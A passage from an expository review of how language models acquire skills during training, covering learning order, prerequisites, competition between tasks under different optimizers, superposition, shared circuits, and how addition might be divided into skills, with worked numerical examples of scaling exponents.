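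The logic model and the bracket model had the same final perplexity on ordinary text, 11.074, despite their different scores. This is hard to reconcile with a single fixed order of learning, in which models with the same loss have the same skills. But logic was not a strict prerequisite, since the model without it also learned most of the material. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of early symbolic training, because Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model with that training reached 80 percent.

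### The order in which language models pass tests

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* follows models through ordinary pretraining, whereas the earlier experiments changed what models practised. It proposes that models learn skills in a stable order, with simpler skills coming before the tasks that combine them. The researchers call this the implicit curriculum. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as giving the plural of a noun or putting a word in capitals, and 38 that combined simple tasks, such as giving the plural in capitals. They tested open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 copies of each saved during training, and recorded when each model's exact-match accuracy on each task first passed 80 percent.

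Models learned the tasks in a similar order. Copying came early, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally multi-step problems. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the two orders averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned a task that combined two others no earlier than either of them. In 19 cases they learned it before one of the two, and in 3 before both.

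If a model learned a composite task and its two components in random order, the composite would come last in a third of cases, or about 25 of 76. The observed count of 54 is well above that, but the comparison favors the hypothesis because the count includes ties, which are common when a model has only about 20 saved copies, and because a composite task that a model never learns cannot come before its components.

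The agreement between models also depends on how learning is defined. When the researchers instead recorded when a model reached half of its own best score on each task, the average correlation fell to 0.53. They suggest that a weak model can reach half of a poor best score early without being able to do the task. A fixed threshold may also partly measure difficulty. Every model has lower accuracy on a hard task throughout training, so it reaches 80 percent late, whatever other skills the task depends on.

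### A composite task passes later anyway

Composite tasks would tend to pass a fixed accuracy threshold after their components even if no skill helped a model learn another. If accuracy on each of two components is 60, 82, 91 and 96 percent in four successive copies of a model, and the model can combine the components as soon as it has them, the product rule gives accuracies of 36, 67, 83 and 92 percent on the composite task. Both components pass 80 percent in the second copy, and the composite task passes in the third. The product of two probabilities cannot exceed either one, so under this rule the composite task never passes first.

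The 54 cases in the expected order are weak evidence that some skills must be learned before others. Differences in frequency could produce the same order, because a combination of two operations is usually rarer in text than either operation alone.

The 22 inversions are more informative, since the product rule predicts none. They suggest that the simple tests did not measure the skills the models used in the composite tasks. All three cases where the composite task came before both components involved finding a first letter. The simple version asks for the first letter of a sentence such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composite versions ask for the first letter of one word, which may be easier. Some composite versions also allow shortcuts. For example, when asked for the first letter of the English translation of the Spanish word "hola", a model can correctly answer h by copying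 the first letter it sees.

*Coupled Scaling* (2026) reanalyzes the published accuracy curves with five thresholds and two measures that need no threshold. It concludes that the apparent curriculum is "sensitive to the comparison and the measure", and that an observed order can reflect both real dependencies between skills and choices of measurement. A direct test would have to change one skill while controlling task structure, and repeat the training with different seeds.

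The implicit curriculum study contains some evidence that composite tasks involve more than their components. The researchers predicted each composite task's accuracy curve from the curves of tasks with similar internal representations in the model. When they used only simple tasks, the average error rose for all nine models, including from 7 to 21 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The correlation between predicted and actual curves fell less, and for two models it rose slightly, so the simple tasks predicted the shape of a curve better than its height.

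This fits the finding that models often have two skills but can't combine them. But it may also reflect which tasks were left for the second prediction. How a model learns to give "-ing" forms in capitals is a good guide to how it learns to give plurals in capitals, and the second prediction excluded the "-ing" task.

### Demand and difficulty

Minniti and colleagues propose a rule in which the order of learning depends on both frequency and prerequisites. Under this rule, the time to learn a quantum is proportional to κ/p. Here p is the quantum's demand, the share of examples that require it, and κ is its conditional complexity, which measures how hard it is to learn given the quanta the network already has. Conditional complexity is higher when the network has to change more, and lower when the examples push the network more directly towards the right change.

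Computing x⁸ may be hard for a network to learn directly, even if every example requires it. If the network first learns to square a number, it only has to square x, then square the result twice more.

Suppose that skill A has a demand of 10 percent and a complexity of 1, and skill B has a demand of 5 percent. B's complexity is 20 for a network that hasn't learned A and 2 for one that has. Learning A takes 1/0.1 = 10 units of time. Learning B directly takes 20/0.05 = 400 units, but learning A and then B takes 10 + 2/0.05 = 50, so the network learns A first. If A's demand were 0.2 percent, A would take 500 units, and the network would learn B directly before it had learned A.

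The researchers tested whether frequency can reverse the order in this way with a problem they call hierarchical sparse parity. Each task has its own parity of two bits. The answer to a parent task is this parity alone. The answer to a child task combines its own parity with the parent's answer using NAND, which gives 0 if both are 1 and 1 otherwise. The network is given only the bits, the name of the task and the correct answer, so it can learn a child task either by building on the parent task or directly from the four bits.

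When child tasks were 1.1 times as frequent as their parents, the networks learned none of the 96 child tasks before its parent. At twice the frequency they learned 7 before their parents, and at five times they learned 73. The tasks were the same in each case, so the order in which a model learns skills can depend on its training data. An order measured in one model may not hold for a model trained on a different mixture.

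This result is compatible with the failure of all 40 networks that practised only the 16-bit composite. Learning directly from four bits is slower than learning through the parent task but still feasible, while learning directly from 16 bits is infeasible at the scale of the experiment. In a deeper hierarchy of 60 tasks, task frequency explained most of the differences in learning time. Each extra level multiplied the time by about 1.14, so a task five levels down would take about twice as long as an equally common task at the top. Minniti and colleagues interpret this to mean that depth moderately slows learning, not that the earlier tasks are strict prerequisites.

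### Losses that fall in steps

When a task combines two parities, its loss can fall in two steps, one as the network learns each parity. Suppose the task is the NAND of two random parities. If the network can compute neither, its lowest possible loss is 0.81 bits, because the answer is 1 three quarters of the time. If it can compute one, that parity is 0 half the time, and the answer must then be 1. The rest of the time the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which gives a loss of 1 bit, so the average loss is 0.5 bits. If the network can compute both parities, the loss is 0.

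This explains why the loss paused near 0.5 bits in Minniti and colleagues' experiment with shared parities. The network had learned the first part by step 750, but the loss stayed near that level for thousands of steps afterward, and the network first answered every case correctly at step 11,400.

The steps are discrete, but how much each of the two parts contributes depends on when the network learns it. Either part reduces the loss by 0.31 bits if the network learns it first and by 0.5 bits if it learns it second.

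### What prerequisites could do to the exponents

Minniti and colleagues also derive a scaling law from a hierarchy of skills. Many predictions use the general skills near the top, while each lower level contains more skills, each used less often. Suppose each level has twice as many skills as the one above, and each skill is used 2.64 times less often. Since 2.64 is about 2^1.4, frequency of use falls with rank k as k^−1.4, which is the usual power law with α = 0.4. The loss curve depends on the relation between these two rates, so hierarchies of quite different shapes can give the same exponent.

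Minniti and colleagues then drop the original model's assumption that every skill needs the same number of parameters and examples. If the k-th skill needs parameters in proportion to k^δ_P, the first n skills together need about n^(1+δ_P). The number of skills that fit into N parameters then grows as N^(1/(1+δ_P)), and the reducible loss falls with the exponent

α/(1 + δ_P)

If the k-th skill needs examples in proportion to k^δ_D, a training set of D examples reaches the rank n at which D · p_n equals n^δ_D. Since p_n is proportional to n^−(α+1), D has to grow as n^(1+α+δ_D), and the exponent for data is

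α/(1 + α + δ_D)

With δ = 0.5, the hundredth skill costs ten times as much as the first. For α = 0.4 the predictions are:

| Value of δ_P and δ_D | Exponent for parameters | Increase in parameters that halves the loss | Exponent for data | Increase in data that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 5.7 times | 0.286 | 11 times |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 13 times | 0.211 | 27 times |

Prerequisites could also make δ negative, if skills low in the hierarchy take fewer resources to learn because a network builds them from parts it already has. The loss would then fall faster than the original model predicts. The first parity experiments had no designed hierarchy, but their networks learned rare subtasks in fewer steps than expected, as if δ for training steps were about −0.27.

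This flexibility removes the theory's most precise prediction. If every skill requires the same resources, the exponent for parameters determines the exponent for data. A parameter exponent of 0.4 implies a data exponent of 0.286, and measuring a different pair would refute the model. If δ_P and δ_D can take any value, some choice of them fits almost any pair of exponents, so the theory could be refuted only by separately measuring the resources that individual skills require.

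Minniti and colleagues tested only the case δ = 0. They built hierarchies with α set to 0.20, 0.25 and 0.34, and trained networks of ten widths on each. The measured parameter-scaling exponents were 0.20, 0.26 and 0.32, close to the α values, but the authors used a single seed and chose some checkpoints to avoid instabilities late in training.

The results for data are much less stable. The predicted exponents were 0.17, 0.20 and 0.25, and the fitted exponents were 0.18, 0.25 and 0.29. When the researchers fitted only the later half of each curve, the exponents dropped to 0.11, 0.15 and 0.12. A power law would have given about the same exponent in both halves. The fits also do not show that the networks used the hierarchy. In one setting, half of all examples came from tasks at the lowest level, which a network might learn directly. The researchers say that a scaling curve alone cannot establish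 the mechanism.

### Plateaus between levels

Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, use prerequisites to explain why performance on a task may stall and then rise again. In their theory, models learn concepts from text and use them to build skills, which are arranged in levels. A model acquires a skill once it has certain skills from the level below and at least one related concept. Two skills on the same level become linked if they occur together often enough in training, and a model can combine any two skills connected by a chain of links.

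In a random network of this kind, large connected groups appear suddenly as links are added. When skills average fewer than one link each, there are only small clusters. At an average of 1.5 links, the largest group contains 58 percent of the skills, and at 3 links it contains 94 percent. The chance that five randomly chosen skills all belong to that group rises from 7 percent at 1.5 links to 74 percent at 3, so a task that needs five skills from one level quickly goes from mostly impossible to mostly possible.

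Suppose a benchmark draws 40 percent of its questions from easy levels, 40 percent from middle levels and 20 percent from hard ones. Accuracy rises to about 40 percent, stays there until the middle levels connect, then rises to about 80 percent and levels off again. A plateau could therefore mean that the model has yet to reach the next group of skills, rather than that scaling has stopped working.

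The theory gives no way to predict which plateaus will end, because it has no method for finding the levels in a real benchmark. It also assumes that a model that can combine skill A with B and B with C can combine A with C. The experiments with separately trained soft prompts cast doubt on this assumption, because skills that worked perfectly alone failed in new combinations.

### When frequency order is enough

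The original scaling law can hold even if many skills have prerequisites. If a model uses the prerequisite every time it uses the advanced skill, the prerequisite is at least as common. A model that learns skills from most to least used then learns each prerequisite first, and its loss curve is the same as for independent skills. In the collection of tasks that Chen and colleagues used, 5 percent of the data was in Spanish, 4 percent was question writing, and 0.2 percent was Spanish question writing. A model that learned the most common skills first would learn Spanish and question writing before Spanish question writing.

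This argument only works if examples of the advanced skill also teach the prerequisite, and in compositional sparse parity they did not. Learning depends on how often a skill appears in a form that a model can learn from. Written text may often lack that form, since people tend to give the result of a sum without showing the carrying.

Frequency order also fails when a skill is needed only to learn other skills. A model might rarely use such a skill in its predictions, so the skill would rank low by frequency even though common skills depend on it.

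The effect on the scaling law depends on how far down the list the prerequisites are. Suppose a training set contains enough examples of every skill down to rank K, but a model can learn a skill only if all its direct and indirect prerequisites are also within that range. If no prerequisite is more than ten times as far down the list as the skill that needs it, the model can still learn every skill down to rank K/10. For α = 0.4, its reducible loss is then at most 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times what it would be without prerequisites. This limit is the same at every scale, so the exponent does not change.

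The exponent does change if the prerequisites of rarer skills are increasingly far down the list. Suppose that every second skill has one prerequisite, which has no prerequisites of its own, and that the prerequisite of the skill at rank k is at about rank k^1.5. The thousandth skill could then be learned only after the one at about rank 32,000. Skills delayed in this way would eventually account for most of the loss, and the exponent for data would fall from 0.286 to 0.19.

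A single rare prerequisite could also hold back many common skills. If the skills behind 10 percent of all predictions depended on it, the total loss would stay higher than it otherwise would be until the model learned the prerequisite, and could then drop suddenly and visibly. Training curves for large language models rarely show such drops after the early stages. This is some evidence that no large share of predictions depends on a prerequisite learned late, but the curve would also be smooth if there were thousands of smaller delays, each affecting a tiny share of predictions.

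## Skills that share parameters and compete in training

Two tasks can affect each other in training even if neither is a prerequisite for the other. They use the same parameters, so a change that improves one may help or harm the other. They also share an optimizer, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes. Nam and colleagues' equations exclude both effects because each skill has two parameters of its own and is learned by plain gradient descent, neither of which is true of ordinary networks.

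### One task after another

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a small network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times as long it would take if learning time were inversely proportional to task frequency. The network made little progress on the rare task until it had learned the common one, and then it learned the rare task quickly. Liu and colleagues call this the Domino effect.

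Prerequisites can produce the same pattern. In another of their experiments, a network learned the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four bits. It began to improve rapidly on the third task right after it had learned the first two. When the researchers replaced the third task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, the network learned that task much later. The network had evidently used the two smaller parities to learn the parity of all four bits. A sequence of learning curves can therefore come from prerequisites, competition, or both.

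### How the optimizer makes tasks compete

The gradient contains one slope for each parameter, which measures how the loss changes when that parameter changes. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its slope. Sign descent changes every parameter by the same amount and uses the slope only for the direction. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each slope by its recent typical size and often behaves like something between the two.

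Suppose a network has four parameters. The best change for task 1 is (10, 10, 10, 10), and the best change for task 2, which is rarer, is (1, −1, 1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so progress on one task does not undo progress on the other. Their sum is (11, 9, 11, 9). Gradient descent changes the parameters in these proportions, so task 2 advances at a tenth of the speed of task 1 from the start. Sign descent uses only the sign of each number, so it changes the parameters by (1, 1, 1, 1) and makes no progress on task 2. Once the network has learned task 1, only (1, −1, 1, −1) is left, and task 2 advances at full speed however rare it is.

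Tasks compete in this way only if they share parameters. If task 1 needed the change (10, 10, 0, 0) and task 2 needed (0, 0, 1, −1), the signs of their sum would be (1, 1, 1, −1), and both tasks would advance at full speed from the start. Liu and colleagues tested this with a loss of four terms, weighted 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Sign descent reduced all four at the same pace when each term had its own parameter, but one after another when every term depended on all four parameters.

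They also tested it in a real network trained to compute x² and y² from x and y, where y was 0 in 99 percent of the examples. In almost all of 100 runs, an ordinary network took at least about twice as long to learn y² as x². When they split the network into two unconnected halves, the two tasks took about the same time in most runs. The split changed neither the data nor the number of neurons, so this is good evidence that sharing parameters causes the delay.

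### Three models of competition

Liu and colleagues describe competition with three models, each simpler than the last. In the Geometry model, every task has a direction in the space of parameters. The skill level s_i measures how far training has moved the parameters in the direction of task i, from 0 at the start to 1 when the network has learned the task. The loss is

L = sum over i of p_i (1 − s_i)²

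This loss is still a sum over skills weighted by how often each is used, so an additive loss does not guarantee that skills are learned independently. In simulations with 1,000 parameters and two orthogonal tasks, the time to learn the rare task under gradient descent grew roughly as 1/p_2, where p_2 is that task's frequency. Under sign descent, it levelled off at twice the time for the common task, and under Adam, it was between the two.

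The Resource model leaves out the individual parameters and treats them as a budget that the tasks divide among themselves. If u_i = 1 − s_i is the part of skill i that the network has not yet learned, then

du_i/dt = −η · p_i u_i / (p_1 u_1 + p_2 u_2 + … + N_0)

where η is an effective learning rate. Each task's share of the budget depends on how common it is and how much of it is left to learn. The constant N_0 stands for waste, such as random movement in skills that the network has already learned. By adjusting N_0 alone, the researchers could match the Geometry model's learning curves for different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of noise.

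If one task is ten times as frequent as another and none of the budget is wasted, the common task starts with 91 percent of the budget. When the network has learned 90 percent of the common task, it has learned 21 percent of the rare one, which now gets 44 percent of the budget. The rare task takes 1.7 times as long as the common one to reach 90 percent. With a hundredfold gap in frequency, it takes 2.1 times as long, and wider gaps hardly increase this figure.

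The Domino model is the extreme case in which nothing is wasted and each skill is far more common than the next. The whole budget goes to the first skill until the network has learned it, then to the second, and so on. Each skill takes the same time t_0 to learn.

### Faster progress with more training steps

If skills take turns, the n-th skill is complete after n · t_0 steps. After T steps the model has learned T/t_0 skills, and since the reducible loss is proportional to n^−α, it falls as

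T^−α

The original model predicts that reducible loss is proportional to T^(−α/(α+1)), where T is the number of training steps. (Liu and colleagues use α for the full exponent of the frequencies, so their α is larger by 1.) For α = 0.4, the exponent rises from 0.286 in the original model to 0.4, so halving the reducible loss takes 5.7 times as many steps instead of 11.3. The hundredth skill takes 100 times as long to learn as the first, instead of 630 times.

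This derivation has a gap, because power-law frequencies do not fall steeply from one skill to the next. At α = 0.4, the hundredth skill is only 1.4 percent more common than the next, so the two would not be learned one after the other. But the Resource model gives the same exponent without assuming a steep fall. In its equation, every skill follows u_i = e^(−p_i x), where x is a measure of training progress shared by all skills. At a given x, the model has mostly learned the roughly x^(1/(α+1)) skills with frequencies above 1/x. Without waste, the total amount of skill grows at a constant rate per training step. The number of learned skills is therefore proportional to T even though many skills are partly learned at once, and the loss again falls as T^−α.

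Waste eventually restores the original exponent. Once the remaining demand, p_1 u_1 + p_2 u_2 + …, is much smaller than N_0, the denominator hardly changes and each skill learns at a speed proportional to its own frequency, regardless of the others. If α is 0.4 and N_0 is 0.05, the change begins at roughly a thousand skills. It could come later in practice, because developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which shrinks N_0.

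Parity networks behave like a mixture of the original model and the Domino model. Liu and colleagues trained networks on 500 subtasks with several settings of Adam. The exponent for training steps depended on the settings, and for the best-performing ones it tended to lie between the two models' predictions. The learning times in Michaud and colleagues' parity experiment also fit this pattern. At α = 0.4 they grew as k^1.13, closer to the Domino model's k than to the original model's k^1.4.

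Sign-based updates do not always speed up learning, however. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, analysed a model that predicts each word from the previous word alone. When frequencies fell more steeply than 1/k, gradient descent gave the exponent α/(α+1), and sign descent with a constant step size scaled worse. When frequencies fell as 1/k, as they roughly do for words, sign descent did better because the number of steps it needed grew with the square root of the vocabulary size, while the number gradient descent needed grew almost in proportion to vocabulary size. Each preceding word has its own parameters in this model, so words do not compete as the tasks in the Domino model do.

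### More skills than dimensions

The tasks so far had directions at right angles to each other. A space with n dimensions has room for only n such directions, so if a network has more skills than dimensions, some of the skills' directions must overlap.

Suppose the directions of two tasks are 120 degrees apart. Moving one unit in the direction of task 1 then lowers skill 2 by half a unit. If 90 percent of examples come from task 1 and 10 percent from task 2, the initial pull on skill 2 is −0.45 from task 1 and only 0.1 from task 2. Skill 2 gets worse until the network has learned most of task 1 and then recovers, so its learning curve is no longer monotonic.

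Two tasks in a plane can both recover fully, but a third may not. If the three tasks' directions are 120 degrees apart, their skill levels add up to zero whatever the parameters are. If the tasks have frequencies of 60, 30 and 10 percent, the total loss is lowest when the skill levels are 2/3, 1/3 and −1, respectively. At that point the total loss has fallen from 1 to 0.6, but the loss on the rarest task has risen from 1 to 4.

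Liu and colleagues simulated up to 100 tasks in ten dimensions. The network never learned some tasks and became worse than guessing at others, and its performance on some rose and fell during training. One cannot calculate the loss of such a network by counting its skills. A larger network would not simply add new skills, since extra dimensions also change how well it performs existing ones.

Overlap also changes how the loss falls with size. If frequencies are proportional to 1/k, then α = 0, and the original model predicts no power-law improvement with more parameters. In a simulation with 1,000 tasks at these frequencies, the Geometry model's loss fell with an exponent of about 0.34 over the range where parameters were scarce.

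### A scaling law from overlap alone

Superposition means storing more features in a network than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is anything the network represents, such as a word or a concept. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied superposition with a toy network that compresses a list of features into m numbers, where m is the network's width, and reconstructs the list. The largest experiments had 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024.

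The researchers could make superposition weak or strong by changing how training affected the size of the weights. When it was weak, the network represented the most common features and ignored the rest, so the loss came from the ignored features. When feature frequencies followed a power law, the loss fell roughly as m^−α, where m is the network's width. This is the additive model with width in place of the number of learned skills.

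When superposition was strong, the network represented every feature, but reading out one feature also picked up a little of the others. The squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, so doubling the width halves this interference. The loss fell roughly as 1/m whether the frequencies followed a power law, an exponential curve or a straight line, with fitted exponents of 1.0, 1.01 and 0.89. The frequencies affected the exponent only when they fell steeply. In simulations, the exponent was about 1 for α up to 0.5 and about 2α above that, though the researchers could not derive where the change occurs.

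If language models are in strong superposition, their scaling exponent carries almost no information about how often they use each skill. For example, inferring skill frequencies from the exponent of the Pythia models' loss curve, α = 0.083, assumes that the loss comes from skills the models haven't learned. That inference would be a mistake if the loss came from overlap between skills.

Liu, Liu and Gore found that in four families of language models, the directions for different tokens overlap by roughly 1/m. This result supports the geometric part of the theory, but it does not show that overlap causes the loss, because random directions would overlap by the same amount. The toy network also only has to preserve the features it receives, whereas a language model has to compute the next word. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) suggests testing whether interference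 predicts how the loss changes with width or feature frequency.

Superposition may also affect training time. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a toy network with 1,024 features. Without superposition, the network learned common features before rare ones, with the exponent α/(α+1) if all features counted equally. With superposition, the exponent was about 1 in the middle of training at every α they tried. In one comparison, the network without superposition had learned about 400 features and barely started on the others, while the network with superposition had made progress on all 1,024. The second network's loss later levelled off because it had too few dimensions.

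Sharing thus had the opposite effect from the Domino model, in which skills are learned one after another. Chen and colleagues used gradient descent, and a fixed random mixing of the features evened out the features' learning speeds. Chen and colleagues do not know why the exponent settles near 1.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and argue that use frequencies hardly affect any of the exponents for large language models. In their account, the exponent for training steps is 1/3 and comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. The frequencies change the height of the loss curve but not its slope. The proposals differ greatly in how much training they require:

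| Account of learning | Exponent for steps | Increase in steps that halves the reducible loss, α = 0.1 | Same, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent skills | α/(α+1) | about 2,000 times | 11.3 times |
| Skills that take turns | α | about 1,000 times | 5.7 times |
| Features in superposition | about 1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| Softmax | 1/3 | 8 times | 8 times |

An experimenter who can set α can distinguish the first two accounts from the last two by varying α and checking whether the slope changes. The slope does change in parity networks, but this result may not carry over to text, because parity networks choose between only two answers and each input belongs to a single subtask.

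### Separate subtasks in the same neurons

Overlap also makes it hard to remove one skill from a trained network while keeping another. Michaud and colleagues tested this with compositional sparse parity, the problem in which training on the components made a composite task learnable. They trained networks with two hidden layers on two families of tasks. Each family had three subtasks and a composite of all three, and the two families shared no bits.

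The researchers then tried to remove the second family while keeping the first composite task. They deleted the neurons that mattered least to the first composite and trained the network on that task for another 1,000 steps. This often failed to destroy the second family, although it would have done so if each family had its own neurons. Even after they had deleted as many neurons as they could while keeping the first composite at 98 percent accuracy, a little further training often restored some accuracy on the second. Some neurons mattered to most of the subtasks in both families.

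How entangled the skills were depended heavily on the random seed. In some networks, the same procedure permanently removed the second family. The tasks and the training method were the same in every network, so whether two skills share neurons depends on more than the skills themselves. The sharing was also avoidable. Before deleting neurons, the researchers trained the networks further on the first composite, with a penalty that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero. They could then delete more neurons, and the second composite did not come back.

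Researchers found a similar problem in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, when they tried to keep only its ability to predict Python code. In one comparison, they removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the dimensions of the model's main internal vector, choosing either at random or by which parts seemed least important for Python. Choosing by importance worked better at first, but after about 5,400 steps of recovery training, both methods gave almost the same loss, about 1.30.

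This suggests that the model has no clearly separate set of Python neurons, but the test is weak. Recovery training may have rebuilt what the random deletions destroyed. The importance estimates were also unreliable for the dimensions of the internal vector. They correlated with the measured effect of a deletion at only 0.05, compared with 0.80 for neurons, so deleting the "least important" dimensions was close to deleting dimensions at random.

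### Shared parts and shared ability

Two tasks share parts if the same components of a network contribute to both. They share an ability if a model that can do one can also do the other. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found a case where one kind of sharing occurs without the other. They studied GPT-2 Medium, an early language model, on two tasks. In the first, it had to continue a text such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a bag to" with the name Anna. In the second, it read a list of three coloured objects and had to give the colour of one of them.

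The researchers identified important attention heads by replacing a head's output with its output on a slightly different text and measuring the effect on the answer. Of the 32 heads important for at least one task, 25 were important for both. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy a word from the text into the answer. Yet the model preferred the right name every time but gave the right colour only 49.6 percent of the time. Guessing among the three colours would score 33 percent.

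The difference came largely from four heads. In the name task, three of them stop the copying heads from attending to the repeated name, and the fourth lowers that name's probability directly. In the colour task, the four heads gave no useful signal. When the researchers forced them to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 percent, with no new mistakes. This shows that the copying heads respond to the same kind of signal in both tasks. The model was still more than one step from solving the colour task, because the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong.

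Other tasks may share far less. Merullo and colleagues note that the name circuit shares essentially no heads with a circuit for judging which numbers are greater, found earlier in the smaller GPT-2 model. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns against assuming that reuse will or won't occur in a new setting. Overlap in a trained network also does not show that training on one task helped the model learn the other.

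Reuse also reduces the number of new parameters a skill needs. The colour task uses 28 heads, but a network that already had all the heads for the name task would need to add only three of them. If every new skill reused the same proportion of existing parts, a network of a given size could hold more skills, but the exponent would stay at α. If rarer skills could reuse more, so that the new parameters for the k-th skill fell as k^−0.2, the exponent for parameters would rise from 0.4 to 0.5.

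## Whether there is one fixed list of skills

Every formula so far ranks skills from most to least used, which requires a list of skills. Michaud and colleagues call this list the Q Sequence, and assume that all well-trained networks start at the top and get further down as they grow. This assumption combines three claims: skills have natural boundaries, all models share one list, and scaling only adds to what a model can already do.

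### Three ways to divide up addition

Addition could count as one skill, as one skill for each length of number, or as one skill for each pattern of carries. One such pattern is a cascading carry, in which one carry causes another. In 147 + 255, the units add up to 12, which carries a 1 into the tens. The tens digits add up to 9, so the extra 1 makes 10 and carries a 1 into the hundreds.

Suppose that a text contains 1,000 sums, of which 500 use one-digit numbers, 300 two-digit numbers and 200 three-digit numbers. Another 450 predictions need the past tense of a verb, and 250 need a closing bracket. If all digits are equally likely in every column, about 400 of the sums have no carry, 570 have only ordinary carries, and 30 have a cascading carry. The ranking then depends on how one divides addition:

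| Rank | Addition as one skill | One skill per length | One skill per carry pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Addition (1,000) | One-digit sums (500) | Sums with ordinary carries (570) |
| 2 | Past tense (450) | Past tense (450) | Past tense (450) |
| 3 | Closing bracket (250) | Two-digit sums (300) | Sums without carries (400) |
| 4 | | Closing bracket (250) | Closing bracket (250) |
| 5 | | Three-digit sums (200) | Sums with a cascading carry (30) |

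Given the same text, a model that learned skills strictly in order of use would learn to add 147 and 255 before any other skill according to the first list, and after every other skill according to the other two.

### How networks divide it

Evidence from inside small transformers supports treating addition as one skill. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) finds the same carry mechanism for sums of 5, 6, 8, 10 and 13 digits. The network computes which columns produce a carry, passes the carries along, and applies them when it writes the answer.

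Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, found more variation within a single model, Google's Gemma-2-2b. They sorted addition problems into 64 classes by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight, and measured how much each attention head contributed to the answers. The important heads differed between problems with two equally long numbers, problems where one number had a single digit, and the rest. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model switches between algorithms.

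Different heads can carry out the same algorithm. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models, using groups of tokens that differed in how common they were in the training text. For each group, they searched for a circuit, a small part of the network that can do the task by itself. The circuits looked different, but connections found for only one group also improved copying for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups gave at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Each search had apparently picked one of several equally good circuits. Sun and colleagues compared which heads mattered but did not test whether the circuit for one class of sums also worked for another.

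Dividing sums by carry pattern helps predict mistakes. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write the first digit of an answer first, so they have to anticipate any carry into it. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that these models look only one column ahead. That is enough for 147 + 293, where the tens digits add up to 13 and must produce a carry, but not for 147 + 255, where the tens digits add up to 9 and the carry depends on the units. In tests on five sets of 100 sums, the models' first-digit errors were concentrated in the two sets where the tens digits added up to 9.

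Gemma's overall accuracy fits guessing less well than Baeumel and colleagues suggest. They calculate that a model that guesses the carry when two digits sum to 9 would get the first digit of the answer right 97.4 percent of the time, close to Gemma's 97 to 98 percent. But their calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, a tenth of the sums are 9, so guessing would give 95 percent. Gemma therefore seems to do better than guessing on these difficult carries.

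Other studies divide addition differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports largely separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits, with other parts of the network handling carries. According to *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026), a network learns each digit of the answer independently. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), networks learn the leading digit first and the units last, the reverse of the order pupils use. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) cites a finding that pretrained language models add with rules of thumb for particular ranges of numbers and have no part dedicated to carrying. These results come from different networks, so they could all be correct, which would mean that networks don't all divide addition the same way.

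Performance tests do not settle the matter either. In *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024), small networks trained on three-digit sums got only 10 to 15 percent of six-digit sums right, as if the two lengths were separate skills. But adding 100 six-digit sums to the training data made accuracy on six-digit sums nearly perfect, so a network that had the first skill needed few examples to learn the second.

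### What a finer list does to the frequencies

Dividing every skill into the same number of parts leaves α unchanged. For example, if each skill becomes ten equal parts, each part is ten times as far down the list and is used a tenth as often, so frequency still falls with rank at the same rate.

The exponent changes if rare skills divide into more parts than common ones. If the k-th skill divides into about k^s equal parts, the first n skills become about n^(1+s) parts, and each part of the n-th skill has a frequency proportional to n^−(α+1+s). The frequencies in the new list still follow a power law, but with α/(1+s) in place of α. For example, if s = 0.5, an α of 0.4 becomes 0.27.

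Minniti and colleagues' theory gives the same exponent for a list in which the k-th skill needs k^0.5 times as many parameters as the first. The exponents for data also agree if the number of examples needed grows in the same way. A short list whose skills need increasing numbers of parameters and examples therefore predicts the same scaling laws as a longer list whose skills all need the same number of each, so we can't determine which list is right from measured exponents.

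Researchers have tried to derive the boundaries between skills from the model itself. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted well and calculated how changing each parameter would affect the loss on each token. They grouped tokens with similar effects, on the theory that these tokens rely on the same mechanism. But they had to choose the number of groups in advance, and the curve of group sizes depends on that choice. They estimate that the curve's slope is uncertain by at least 0.2.

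Sparse autoencoders also don't produce one fixed list. These auxiliary networks break a model's internal activity into a list of features, and the researcher chooses the list's length. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that longer lists contained features missing from shorter ones, so the shorter lists were incomplete. Features in the longer lists also often broke down into combinations of features from a shorter list, so they were not basic units. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for other methods or choose whatever length suits their task.

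### How long the list would have to be

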